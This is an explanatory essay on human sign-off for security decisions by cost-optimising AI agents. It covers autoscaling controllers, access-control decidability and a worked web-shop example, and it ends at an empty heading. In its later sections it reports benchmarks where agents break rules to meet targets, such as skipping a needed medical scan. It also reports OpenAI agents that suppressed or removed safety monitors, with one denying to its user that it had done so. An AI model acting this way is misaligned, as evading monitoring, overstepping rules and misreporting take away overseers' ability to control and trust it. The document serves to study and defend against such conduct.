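# Keeping human sign-off on security decisions made by AI systems that optimise for efficiency

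## Systems that tune infrastructure for cost and speed

An optimiser is an AI system that chooses settings or actions to improve a measured quantity, such as a monthly bill or the time a web page takes to load. This quantity is the optimiser's target, which some studies call a key performance indicator (KPI). Companies use optimisers to run cloud services, computer networks and industrial plant. The optimisers do work that engineers once did by hand, such as renting more machines before a busy hour, releasing them afterwards and setting the temperature of a server hall.

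Some of the settings an optimiser can change also protect the system. Encryption takes processor time, logs take up storage, and a spare server costs money even when idle, so a search for savings will eventually reach them. An operator may want the savings but still want a person to approve any change to these protections before it happens. Whether the operator can have both depends a good deal on which settings the optimiser can change and when the person can approve or reject a change.

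### The optimisation loop

All these systems repeat the same loop. The optimiser reads measurements, proposes a change, applies it, and measures again to see whether the target has improved. A household thermostat does this with one measurement and one switch.

*STARIXNet* (Abdulaal, Aytekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version at the retailer Walmart. The system sets how many copies of a program should run, since customers wait if there are too few and Walmart pays for idle machines if there are too many. About every 30 seconds, a small neural network takes in recent readings such as processor use, incoming requests and network traffic, and produces several forecasts of the load. Each forecast is based on a different kind of pattern, such as the daily rhythm or the trend of the last few minutes. The software takes the highest value in each forecast, because guessing too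 low does more harm than guessing too high, and then combines these values, for instance by taking their median.

The software then converts the forecast load into a number of copies. For each measurement, it divides the forecast by what one copy can carry at the intended level of use, and it keeps the largest result. The benchmark in the paper allowed 10 requests and 25,000 bytes of network traffic per copy. A forecast of 300 requests and 500,000 bytes would require 30 copies for the requests and 20 for the traffic, so the system would request 30. Kubernetes, the open-source software that starts and stops the copies, carries out the request within a set minimum and maximum. Short waiting periods keep the number from swinging up and down. The loop starts again half a minute later.

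Abdulaal and colleagues report resulting savings of 10% to 50% of cloud costs, depending on how each team had previously scaled its service. These are the company's own figures. Learned controllers also run industrial equipment. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% from one that cooled a production data centre, and notes that critics faulted an earlier claim of a 40% cut at Google because it had not been peer reviewed.

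Apparent savings also depend on what the optimiser is compared with. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, compared six learning algorithms in simulation with a simple rule that aims to keep processor use at 70%. The rule was the cheapest on all six traffic patterns, excluding one algorithm that cut the service to a single copy. On traffic with sudden bursts, the PPO algorithm missed the agreed service level 54% less often than the rule but cost 24% more. Operators weighing an optimiser's savings against its risks should probably count only what it saves beyond a well-tuned rule, which may be much less than the headline figure.

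### Trained controllers and language-model agents

A trained controller picks from a list of actions that its designers wrote in advance. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues the controller reads six numbers every 15 seconds: processor use, memory, request rate, response delay, error rate and the current number of copies. It then has five options. It can remove two copies, remove one, change nothing, add one or add two. Its target at each step, which it tries to make as large as possible, is

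target = −(0.01 × number of copies + 1.0 if the service misses its agreed level)

The penalty for one miss therefore equals the cost of running 100 copies for a step, when the controller can run at most 10. Even so, an algorithm called DDPG settled on a single copy in every training run, which gave it the lowest bill in the study and the worst record of missed service levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DDPG outputting continuous numbers when the controller can only act in whole copies, and perhaps also to too little training.

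So a controller can go badly wrong even with a sensible target, but it can only do damage through the actions on its list. DDPG gave the service too few machines, but no sequence of those five actions could have switched off a log or opened a firewall. Other recent controllers have lists about as short. *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments* (2026) allows removing one copy, adding one or making no change. The controller in *Learning to Remember* (2026) chooses among twelve combinations of four levels of processor use and three multipliers on incoming traffic, and the software clips every choice to the limits of the deployment.

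An agent is an optimiser built on a language model. It receives a goal in ordinary words and pursues it through tools such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface, taking only actions those tools accept. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) made an early case for handing cloud management to such agents. Its preliminary study covered agents working through programming libraries, the command line, files that describe infrastructure as code, and the web portals that human administrators use.

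Such agents are now commercial products. In March 2026 Microsoft released Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent for general use. By its own count, the company had more than 1,300 of these agents at work internally, and they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. Microsoft says customers can use the agent to automate any operation they perform through the Azure command line. The services it covers include network security groups, which are sets of firewall rules that control which machines can connect to each other. Microsoft (2026) also lists cost reviews among the agent's uses. An agent reviewing costs could therefore also change firewall rules, if its permissions allow it.

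That condition matters because cost agents differ widely in what they are allowed to do. In June AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, released a preview of its FinOps Agent; FinOps means managing cloud spending. The agent answers questions about bills, investigates sudden rises and points out idle machines. In the user guide AWS (2026) lists only three actions that affect anything outside the agent: opening an issue in the ticketing system Jira, commenting on an issue, and posting a message to the chat service Slack. The agent's permissions, set out in AWS's *FinOpsAgentAgentPolicy* (2026), are consistent with that list. The policy allows more than a hundred actions, but nearly all of them only read data, and the few that write apply to the agent's own scheduling rules. Microsoft's *Optimization capabilities in Agents (preview) in Azure Copilot* describes a similarly limited tool, which can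 write a script to carry out its cost recommendations but cannot run it.

All three products use language models, but the harm they could do on their own differs greatly because they have different tools and permissions. There is commercial pressure to expand those tools and permissions. AWS already offers automation that saves a copy of disks no machine is using and then deletes them. CNCF (2026), a foundation for cloud software, forecast agents that would remove abandoned resources by themselves and swap one type of resource for another to meet spending targets.

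### Configuration, permissions and what security protects

A configuration is the stored settings that determine how a system runs, such as the size of its machines, how long it keeps its logs and which addresses may connect to it. Optimisers work on the configuration because changing it can completely alter a system's behaviour without changing the program code.

A permission is a rule about what a person or piece of software may do to a particular part of a system. The FinOps Agent has permission to look up a customer's virtual machines but not to stop them. AWS advises customers to grant only the permissions that a task requires, a principle known as least privilege. Permissions are themselves part of the configuration, and an agent that is allowed to edit them can widen its own.

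Security specialists usually aim to protect three properties of information and systems. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* (2024), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, takes its definitions of them from a publication by NIST, the American standards institute. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy it. Availability means that people can reach and use it reliably and on time. For an online shop, a leaked customer list is a failure of confidentiality, a tampered price is a failure of integrity, and a site outage is a failure of availability. By this standard, even DDPG, with its five harmless-looking actions, harmed one of the three properties.

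### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system must wait for their decision before it acts, and on the loop when the system keeps running while they watch and may step in. chiefmartec's *Not all humans in the loop are equal* makes this distinction and notes that people often use "human in the loop" as if the human could have only one role.

Someone on the loop may learn of a change only after it has taken effect. That is tolerable if the system makes a machine too small, since an engineer can enlarge it again in minutes. It is much less tolerable if the system deletes records or leaves access open overnight. Sign-off, meaning a named person's decision to allow a specific action before it takes effect, requires someone in the loop.

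Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two modes for Azure SRE Agent. In review mode, the agent proposes an infrastructure change and an administrator approves or denies it. In autonomous mode, the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. Permissions separately determine whether the agent can reach a resource, and the agent must satisfy both its permissions and its run mode. Review is the general default, but scheduled tasks default to autonomous, so it's worth checking which mode a nightly cost-cutting job runs in. Microsoft also recommends autonomous mode for cost reports and review mode for security alerts. Because these recommendations are based on a job's subject, they don't settle which mode to use for a cost job that ends in a proposal to change a firewall.

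Putting a person in the loop also leaves open which actions should wait for approval. Baumann, in *Human in the Loop*, reports a definition from the research firm Gartner in which a trained person approves each "significant" action before it proceeds. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as significant, and an agent with a cost target is poorly suited to make that decision.

### A worked example: the web shop

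The following case and its figures are invented. A web shop pays $100,000 a month for cloud services. Its owners give an agent access to the cloud provider's command line and tell it to cut the bill. The agent finds six possible changes.

| Option | Change | Monthly saving (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Use smaller machines at night | 6,000 |
| B | Remove an idle standby copy of the system | 9,000 |
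| C | Keep audit logs for 30 days instead of 365 | 4,000 |
| D | Switch off encryption between internal services | 2,000 |
| E | Merge 400 firewall rules into 60 broader ones | 1,000 |
| F | Widen one service's permissions to avoid failed calls | 500 |
| | Total | 22,500 |

An audit log records who did what in a system, and when. Under option C, an investigator who learned of a break-in two months late would find the relevant entries gone. Option D would let anyone who gets inside the shop's network read what its services send one another. Broader firewall rules would admit connections that the narrower ones refused. Option F fixes a service whose requests fail because it lacks a permission, but does so by giving the service more access than it had. The bill shows how much each of the six options saves, but none of these effects on security.

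Options C to F together come to 7,500 dollars, a third of the total. Option A accounts for 6,000 dollars. Option B is the largest item and the hardest to classify, because an idle standby copy looks like waste until the main system fails.

The shop could forbid C to F and give up the 7,500 dollars, but in practice that could reduce the savings from A too. The command-line tool that resizes machines can also edit firewall rules, so removing it would stop the resizing as well as the firewall edits. Requiring human sign-off also affects A more than C. C needs only one decision, which can wait until Monday, while A shrinks the machines every evening and grows them every morning, about sixty changes a month. If each of those changes has to wait for someone who has gone home, the shop loses much of the 6,000 dollars in savings.

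Engineers have three main designs for holding such changes back. A fixed constraint builds the limit into the agent's choice problem, so the agent never chooses an option outside it. A protected rule set puts the rules in a separate component that enforces them and that the agent has no permission to change. An approval gate holds an action until an authorised person approves or refuses it. The shop, like anyone who runs an optimiser on a live system, needs to know whether these designs, alone or together, can withhold C to F from the agent without losing most of the benefit of A.

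## What makes a decision security-relevant

The web shop's owners can look at each of their agent's six options and decide whether it needs sign-off. But an agent with a command line can make thousands of different changes, so the owners need a rule for which changes require sign-off, and they have to write it before they know what the agent will propose.

### By object, by effect and by context

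The simplest rule is to count a change as security-relevant if it touches anything on a list of settings. *AC-6(1) Authorize Access To Security Functions*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces such a list from NIST's catalogue of security controls. It includes system accounts, permissions, the choice of events to audit, intrusion detection, firewall rules and encryption key management, among others. Software can apply this kind of rule instantly. Texas A&M University's *CM-4 Security Impact Analysis* requires an owner's approval for all changes to "security-related" resources, which only works once someone has decided which resources those are.

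NIST's glossary defines a *security-relevant change* by its effect, as any change to a system's configuration, environment, information, functions or users that could alter the risk to its continued operation. Taken literally, this includes option A, because smaller machines cope less well with a sudden rush of customers. It probably includes nearly everything an optimiser does. Under a narrower, more useful definition, a decision is security-relevant if it changes who can read, alter or interrupt a system, or whether anyone would notice them doing so.

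Under a definition by context, whether a decision is security-relevant also depends on where the change happens. Switching off encryption exposes real customers' data on a payment service but harms nobody on a test system with invented customers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent whose actions are checked by an automated reviewer that takes context into account. Users specify which code repositories, storage and internal services lie inside their trust boundary. The reviewer can then treat an upload to the company's own storage as routine and the same upload to an outside address as a possible leak. By default it trusts only the repository the user is working in.

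| Option | By object | By effect | What the answer depends on in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: smaller machines at night | Not listed | Access unchanged; an outage if the machines are too small | Whether a sale or an attack brings heavy traffic at night |
| B: remove the standby copy | Not listed | Nothing until the main system fails, then an outage | Whether another standby exists |
| C: keep logs for 30 days | Unclear | Older break-ins leave no trace | Whether the system holds anything sensitive |
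| D: no internal encryption | Listed | Intruders can read internal traffic | Whether that traffic crosses a shared network |
| E: merge firewall rules | Listed | Depends on the exact rules | What the newly admitted machines could reach |
| F: wider permissions | Listed | One service gains access | Who controls that service |

A list can miss security-relevant decisions. Option B is not listed, but it is security-relevant by effect, because losing the standby makes the shop easier to interrupt, whether by accident or by attack. A list could also miss option C, because NIST's control refers to settings for which events to audit, and option C changes only how long the entries are kept.

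E poses the opposite difficulty, because a list flags every change to a firewall rule, including changes that only tidy the rules. Suppose four rules let machines 1, 2, 3 and 4 connect to the customer database. One rule for machines 1 to 4 grants the same access. But if the old rules admitted machines 1, 2 and 7, a merged rule for machines 1 to 7 also admits 3, 4, 5 and 6. Both merges look like tidying in a change request. Telling them apart requires calculating which machines each rule admits, and whether the extra access matters depends on what machines 3 to 6 are.

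The definitions are more useful together than alone. NIST combines two of them in a control reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*. The control defines security-relevant information by its possible effect on security functions, then lists examples. The list allows a quick check, and the possible effect is the standard for judging whether the list is adequate.

### Harmless changes that add up

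All three definitions, as most people would apply them, look at one change at a time. This is a mistake when changes interact. Take roles, which are named bundles of permissions that a program receives when it runs. In the shop, a nightly reporting job runs under a role called "reports", which can read stock figures. The agent may start programs, but not under that role. Two requests then arrive:

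1. Let the agent start programs under "reports", so that it can rerun failed reports at night.
2. Let "reports" read the customer database, so that the shop can stop paying for a separate copy of the data.

| Changes in force | Agent can use "reports" | "Reports" can read customer records | Agent can read customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No |
| Only 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Only 2 | No | Yes | No |
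| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each request has a sensible purpose, and neither alone gives the agent access to customers. The agent gains that access once both changes are in place. A reviewer would notice this only by comparing the later change with every permission already in force, including ones that a colleague approved months earlier.

A step can be security-relevant without changing any setting. In one incident Anthropic describes, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The search changed nothing, but a token would have let the next command do things the user never authorised. Anthropic's reviewer therefore treats a chain of joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer judges the script. This handles steps that are close together, but it would be much harder to recognise two approvals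 from different months as parts of one chain.

In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) wrote that supposedly secure systems often failed because simple protection rules can "interact in extremely complex ways". They added that informal arguments often overlook the subtleties that an adversary can exploit.

### The access matrix and the leak question

A thorough reviewer would want to know whether any sequence of permitted changes from the present state could give a particular right to someone who should not have it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no general method can answer this question.

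Their model is a table, the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, meaning a person or program that can act, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too. Each cell holds the rights that the subject has over the object, such as "read" or "own". Commands change the table. A command first tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. For example:

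if *owner* has "own" over *file*, then enter "read" into the cell for *friend* and *file*

There are only six operations: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. Commands can't contain loops or test for the absence of a right.

A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not contain it. A state is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands, of any length, ends in such a leak. Some leaks are acceptable, such as sharing a file on purpose, so asking whether a state is safe is useful only after setting trusted subjects aside. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted subjects from the table. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, object that a leak may still depend on a trusted subject as an intermediate step, so they keep the subject in the table but assume it starts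 no changes. In the shop, the administrators are trusted and the agent is not. The question is then whether the agent could gain the right to read customer records without an administrator changing anything.

The proof shows that the table can simulate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, following a finite set of rules. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues represent each tape cell by a subject. The symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself, and each subject owns the next. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones, and when the machine moves past the end of the used tape, a command creates a new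 subject. The right that stands for the final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always determine whether a right can leak could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, so no such algorithm exists.

Harrison and colleagues concluded that no single algorithm works for every system, and that no algorithm can classify every state of one particular system. They also noted that an algorithm may well exist for a given system that somebody runs.

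### Systems simple enough to check

Harrison and colleagues found that the question becomes answerable if each command performs only one operation. The shortest sequence that leads to a leak then has a limited length, so an algorithm can search all the possibilities. With *g* kinds of right, *s* subjects and *o* objects at the start, their limit is

*g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 steps

For 5 kinds of right, 20 subjects and 100 objects, that comes to 10,606. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the proof, which had ignored cases where someone loses a right and regains it. Their repaired proof gives somewhat higher limits, but the question can still be answered. But the restriction is severe, because a single-operation command can't both create a file and make its creator the owner. Harrison and colleagues called such systems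 "not terribly realistic".

Banning the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question answerable, though the check may take impractically long. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports that if nobody can delete anything, an algorithm can answer the question as long as each command tests only one condition, but not if commands may test two.

The take-grant model lets subjects create new subjects and objects, but is still quick to check. It represents the system as a network of subjects and objects, connected by arrows labelled with rights, and allows four moves. A subject with the "take" right over another party can copy any right that party holds. A subject with the "grant" right over another party can give that party any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new objects or subjects, and remove their own rights.

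Even these four moves can produce surprises. Suppose a scheduler can read customer records and can take rights from the agent, while the agent has no rights over the scheduler. This looks like a one-way arrangement that favours the scheduler. But if both cooperate, the agent can get the records in four steps:

1. The agent creates a new object, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The scheduler takes the grant right over that object from the agent.
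3. The scheduler grants the object its own right to read customer records.
4. The agent takes that right from the object.

In the general result Bishop describes, rights can travel in either direction along a take or grant arrow between two cooperating subjects, so any group of subjects joined by such arrows effectively pools its rights. The test finds these groups, checks which of them connect through passive objects, and looks for an unbroken chain to the subject in question from someone who holds the right. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) presents such a method, with a running time that grows in proportion to the size of the network.

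This speed comes with less flexibility. A subject can grant the right to read without the right to write, but "take" can't be limited in the same way. Whoever holds it over another party can copy any right that party has. Ordinary access schemes may offer a better balance of speed and flexibility. Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that the question is unanswerable in schemes where owners decide who may use their files. For Graham-Denning, a well-known scheme of this kind, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input size, so doubling the input makes it take roughly eight times as long.

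### Listing the dangerous or listing the safe

The 1976 theorem supports an argument that no list of security-relevant settings can be complete:

1. A change is security-relevant if it gives someone access they should not have, at once or through later changes that the rules permit.
2. Sorting changes correctly therefore requires an answer to the leak question for the state that each change produces.
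3. Where subjects can create others and pass on rights under general rules, no algorithm answers that question in every case.
4. Checking a change against a finite list is an algorithm.
5. So no list sorts every change correctly in every such system.

The argument is valid, but the theorem rules out only a perfect list, one that misses no dangerous change and raises no false alarms. A cautious list is still possible, since a list that includes every possible change misses nothing dangerous, though it raises many false alarms.

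Lists are also incomplete for a more ordinary reason, which is that nobody thinks of everything. For example, when the automated reviewer for Anthropic's agent takes over, the software cancels any permissions users have already given that are known to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as unrestricted use of the command line. Anthropic calls this a best effort and concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

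One reply to the third premise is to restrict the system until the leak question can be answered. The shop could fix its set of roles and forbid the agent to create or edit any, which would also make its access rules easier to analyse automatically. Option F would then be available only if a person made the change. The shop would also have to run every extra copy of a program under an existing role, because otherwise scaling up for a busy hour would create new subjects with new rights. These restrictions seem modest. The larger problem is that the answer covers only rights in a model. Bishop points out that the real system must also implement the model correctly, and that information can spread even when no right is passed on. A program that copies customer records to a shared folder exposes them to anyone who can read the folder. The matrix also doesn't record how long logs are kept or whether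 a standby copy exists, so B and C would still need human judgement.

The other reply is to list the safe changes and require sign-off for everything else. Forgetting a safe change then only delays a harmless saving, whereas forgetting an entry on a list of dangerous changes lets harm through. The shop's safe list could have a single entry, which lets the agent resize the web servers between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., within set sizes, without changing their number, roles, network or software. Option A then runs unattended, about sixty times a month, and B to F go to a person. A right can leak only when a change enters one, and resizing under this entry never does, so no sequence of these changes can widen anyone's access. The minimum size must be large enough to guard against an outage.

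A list of changes considered safe to make without review can include some that affect security. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021) lets organisations approve some types of change in advance, such as security patches from a vendor, and exempt others from change control. Its examples of typically exempt changes include creating, removing and updating accounts, yet NIST's control catalogue counts establishing accounts as a security function. Human administrators presumably follow separate procedures for accounts, but an agent given the same exemption could create an account with nobody reviewing it. Later review would not catch the mistake, because under CSF Tools' *CM-3*, a copy of another NIST control, an organisation reviews only the types of change it has already decided to control.

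Even a correct safe list costs the shop money. Options B to F would save 16,500 dollars a month, so each day they wait costs up to 550 dollars in savings that a person might have approved. Any new kind of saving the agent finds will also wait, even if it is harmless. The owners will feel some pressure to add broader entries to the list, and each one must be checked, as the first was, for whether any sequence of the listed changes could open a path that none of them opens alone.

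## Why efficiency targets push against security settings

Protection uses money, time or computing power. An optimiser's target includes these resources but not the harm the protection prevents, so options C to F on the web shop's list all count as savings.

Option D switches off encryption between internal services and saves 2,000 dollars a month. If this adds a 1% risk each month of a theft that would cost the shop 500,000 dollars, the average loss is 5,000 dollars a month. The owners are then 3,000 dollars a month worse off on average, while the agent's target shows a gain of 2,000. In 99 months out of 100 nobody steals anything and the shop's accounts show the same gain, so it can take a long time to discover the mistake from experience.

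The owners could try writing every protection into the target, but they would probably forget some. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the problem to contracts between people, which usually, and perhaps necessarily, leave some situations out. People fill many of these gaps by drawing on shared laws and customs. An engineer whose boss asks for a smaller bill knows that customers' data must stay private, but a controller trained only to reduce the bill lacks that background.

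The problem is worse when losses are delayed. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models an agent that stops bearing losses when its task ends, while the person it works for continues to bear them. The shop's agent is in a similar position if the owners judge it on this month's bill, since the losses from option C appear only after a break-in.

### What happens to qualities the target leaves out

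Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this argument into a theorem. They describe the world by *L* attributes, qualities a person cares about, such as low cost, speed and privacy. The person's utility, an overall measure of how good things are, rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes share limited resources, so they cannot all rise indefinitely. The optimiser's target counts only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*), and the optimiser keeps going until the target is as close as possible to its best achievable value.

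Their first result is that if this process settles, every attribute outside the target ends at its lowest possible level. They prove this by supposing that one of these attributes is still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly frees some of the shared resource, which the optimiser can spend on an attribute in the target. The target can then still rise, so the process has not settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest level of an attribute may be tolerable. But by the second result, optimisation will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and if moving too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the second condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is closed and bounded.) The second condition typically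 holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses.

The paper's own example is a website that recommends content. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The owner's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The target includes only revenue and engagement. The table uses those formulas with invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

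| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Target | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The target rises throughout, but utility rises to 20 and then drops below its starting value. An owner who checked partway through would have seen both improve and might have decided that the optimiser could run unattended. The same could happen at the shop if the optimiser first resizes oversized machines, with good results, and later cuts protections, with bad ones.

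The theorem's assumptions limit what it predicts for a real system. On this argument, an optimiser has little reason to remove a firewall rule that uses almost no resources, because removing it would free almost none. The argument also doesn't apply to settings the optimiser can't change. Even where it does apply, an optimiser may stop long before it has made every possible saving. So the theorem describes where unlimited optimisation leads, but not how likely a particular agent is to get there or how soon.

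Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. In the first, the optimiser holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that a suitably chosen target rises only when utility does. They concede that this is hard in practice because the omitted attributes may be numerous and unknown. In the second, a person revises the target at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes nothing, the target always counts what the person currently cares about most, and the world changes slowly compared with the person's reactions. The last condition is demanding for controllers that act every 15 or 30 seconds.

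### Language-model agents with a target to meet

Language models have learned a great deal about what people value besides a low bill, so we can't tell from the theorem alone how agents will behave. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Their ODCV-Bench has 40 scenarios in which an agent uses a command line to work on a task with a KPI. The agent's instructions include ethical, legal or safety rules, and breaking them is often the easiest way to reach the KPI.

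One scenario has a cost target much like the shop's. An agent must recommend tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever, and its instructions require a "green" cost rating. The smaller of two Qwen models read the rating program and found that green meant spending 500 dollars or less. It ordered 450 dollars of laboratory tests and left out the scan that could reveal an emergency. The larger model ordered the scan and accepted a red rating.

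Each scenario comes in two wordings. In the mandated wording, the agent is ordered to achieve the result, while in the incentivised wording it is only told how desirable the result would be. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on both, for up to 80 runs per model. Four language models then scored each run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more meant an intentional violation. Li and colleagues used the median score, excluding any score a model gave its own run.

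Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations. Llama-4-Maverick broke the rules in 16.2% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%. The other nine models did so in at least a quarter of their runs, with Grok-4.20 reaching 62.8%. Ordering models to meet a KPI was only slightly riskier than mentioning one. Among the 473 pairs where both wordings produced a valid run, models broke the rules in 159 of the mandated runs and 139 of the incentivised ones. Both wordings mention a KPI, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the same models would break the rules without one.

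ODCV-Bench provides less evidence about security settings in particular. Nearly half of its scenarios are medical, and none of its six domains is cloud or network administration. Only a few scenarios are closely related, such as one about a data-privacy leak, where 4.2% of runs ended in a violation. That low figure offers little reassurance, because small changes to a scenario can greatly change the violation rate. Models manipulated statistics in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% of runs in a nearly identical task for a grant renewal.

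Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test. Researchers can use it to compare models on the same scenarios, but it does not estimate how often agents misbehave in real use or show that any model is safe. The scenarios are synthetic, and no human checked the judges' scores, although in 96.5% of cases at least three of the four judges agreed on whether a run was a violation.

### Targets that the rules put out of reach

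Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied the narrower situation in which keeping the rules makes the task difficult or impossible. They adapted three existing tests of agents, covering travel planning, web browsing and software tool use, and added a medical scenario. In one case, the agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using air travel, but the railway timetable shows that the fastest train arrives five hours late. After several more attempts, the agent books a flight, reasoning that the urgency justifies an exception. With the same timetable but no mention of urgency, it keeps the rule and explains that no permitted route exists.

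Jiang and Tang measured the average share of applicable rules that the agent followed at each step under low and high pressure. They also measured the share of tasks in which it reached the goal, whether or not it broke a rule on the way. If a task was impossible within the rules, a justified refusal also counted as success.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
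|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

All five models followed fewer rules under pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success, which describes GPT-4o well but the other models less well. Only GPT-4o and Llama reached more goals under pressure, and Gemini, whose rule-following fell the most, reached fewer. Some of the decline in rule-following may come from harder tasks. All five models are old, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

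None of the measures tested in the paper came close to removing the problem. Its main remedy, pressure isolation, separates the part of the agent that plans from the urgent messages and repeated failures that build up during the task. Under high pressure, this raised the share of rules kept from 46.8% to 55.8% for Gemini, but only from 54.5% to 56.1% for GPT-4o. For Qwen3-32B, isolation reached 35.4%, while repeating the rules prominently in the instructions reached 40.9%. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan first made it keep slightly fewer rules. In preliminary tests, having a separate checker inspect each plan before the agent carried it out improved results by just 3.2%.

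The web shop's owners could create such a conflict without noticing. Suppose they tell the agent to cut the bill by 20%, or 20,000 dollars. Options A and B together save only 15,000 dollars. To save the other 5,000, the agent must shorten the logs and also either switch off encryption or merge the firewall rules. Asking the agent to save whatever it can by resizing machines would avoid the conflict. Owners should check that the safe changes can save enough before they set a fixed target.

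### Pressure, misreading or imitation

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its own agents weakened the monitoring of their work. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes both cases in detail. Both agents were doing ordinary internal engineering jobs, with no reported cost target.

The first agent ran on the model GPT-6.1 Sol. A researcher had asked it to build test tasks from employees' comments on a workplace chat service, without posting any messages there. When a monitor that looks for misbehaviour stalled, the agent first reasoned that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. It later reversed that conclusion and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them.

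The second agent ran on GPT-6 Astra and was copying part of a program from another project. It had clear instructions never to disable the monitor, but when it passed the job to a helper agent, it asked for monitoring only "as appropriate". The finished program had no monitor, and when the user asked why, the agent denied removing it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the two events to 3 and 6 October. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, neither incident led to a break-in at an outside service.

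One explanation is that the agents were under pressure to meet their target, which was to finish the job. This fits the Sol case reasonably well, because the monitor had stalled and was holding up the work. It fits the Astra case less well, because nothing in Zorz's account suggests that the monitor was in the way.

Misread instructions are a second possible explanation, and both cases involve one. A ban on chat messages grew into a ban on alerts, and a firm rule became vague when one agent passed it to another. But misreading can't fully explain either case. The Sol agent had already interpreted its instruction sensibly before changing course, and Astra made its denial in answer to a direct question. Results from ODCV-Bench also suggest that agents often commit violations they can recognise as wrong. When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, seven of the eleven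 models with violations recognised at least 82% of their own violations as unethical. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the question directed the models' attention to ethics.

The agents may also have been imitating engineers. People silence alerts that interrupt their work and copy code without asking what the original left out. A model trained on records of human work could pick up both habits. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that agents may reproduce deceptive behaviour common among people, but they did not test this.

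The evidence is strongest for the first explanation in the case of agents under pressure to meet a target, because Jiang and Tang varied the pressure and found that agents followed the rules less as it increased. Nobody has run an equivalent test for the OpenAI cases. OpenAI is also considering a less innocent possibility, that its models have a particular tendency to evade monitoring, and says it does not yet have "a satisfying explanation". It plans to compare matched pairs of tasks, rerun the agents from the same point and examine the models' internal activity. A useful pair would be the same job delayed once by a safety monitor and once by an equally troublesome component unrelated to safety. If agents removed both equally often, a general tendency to remove whatever delays them would be a better explanation than a specific tendency to evade monitoring.

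Clearer wording might have helped the Sol agent, but Astra's initial wording was already clear, and the rule was lost during delegation. OpenAI's immediate response was to make the automated reviewer that checks its coding agents look specifically for attempts to disable monitoring and block them. This can work whatever the agent's reasons were, so an operator need not wait to learn them before acting.

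### Training as a remedy

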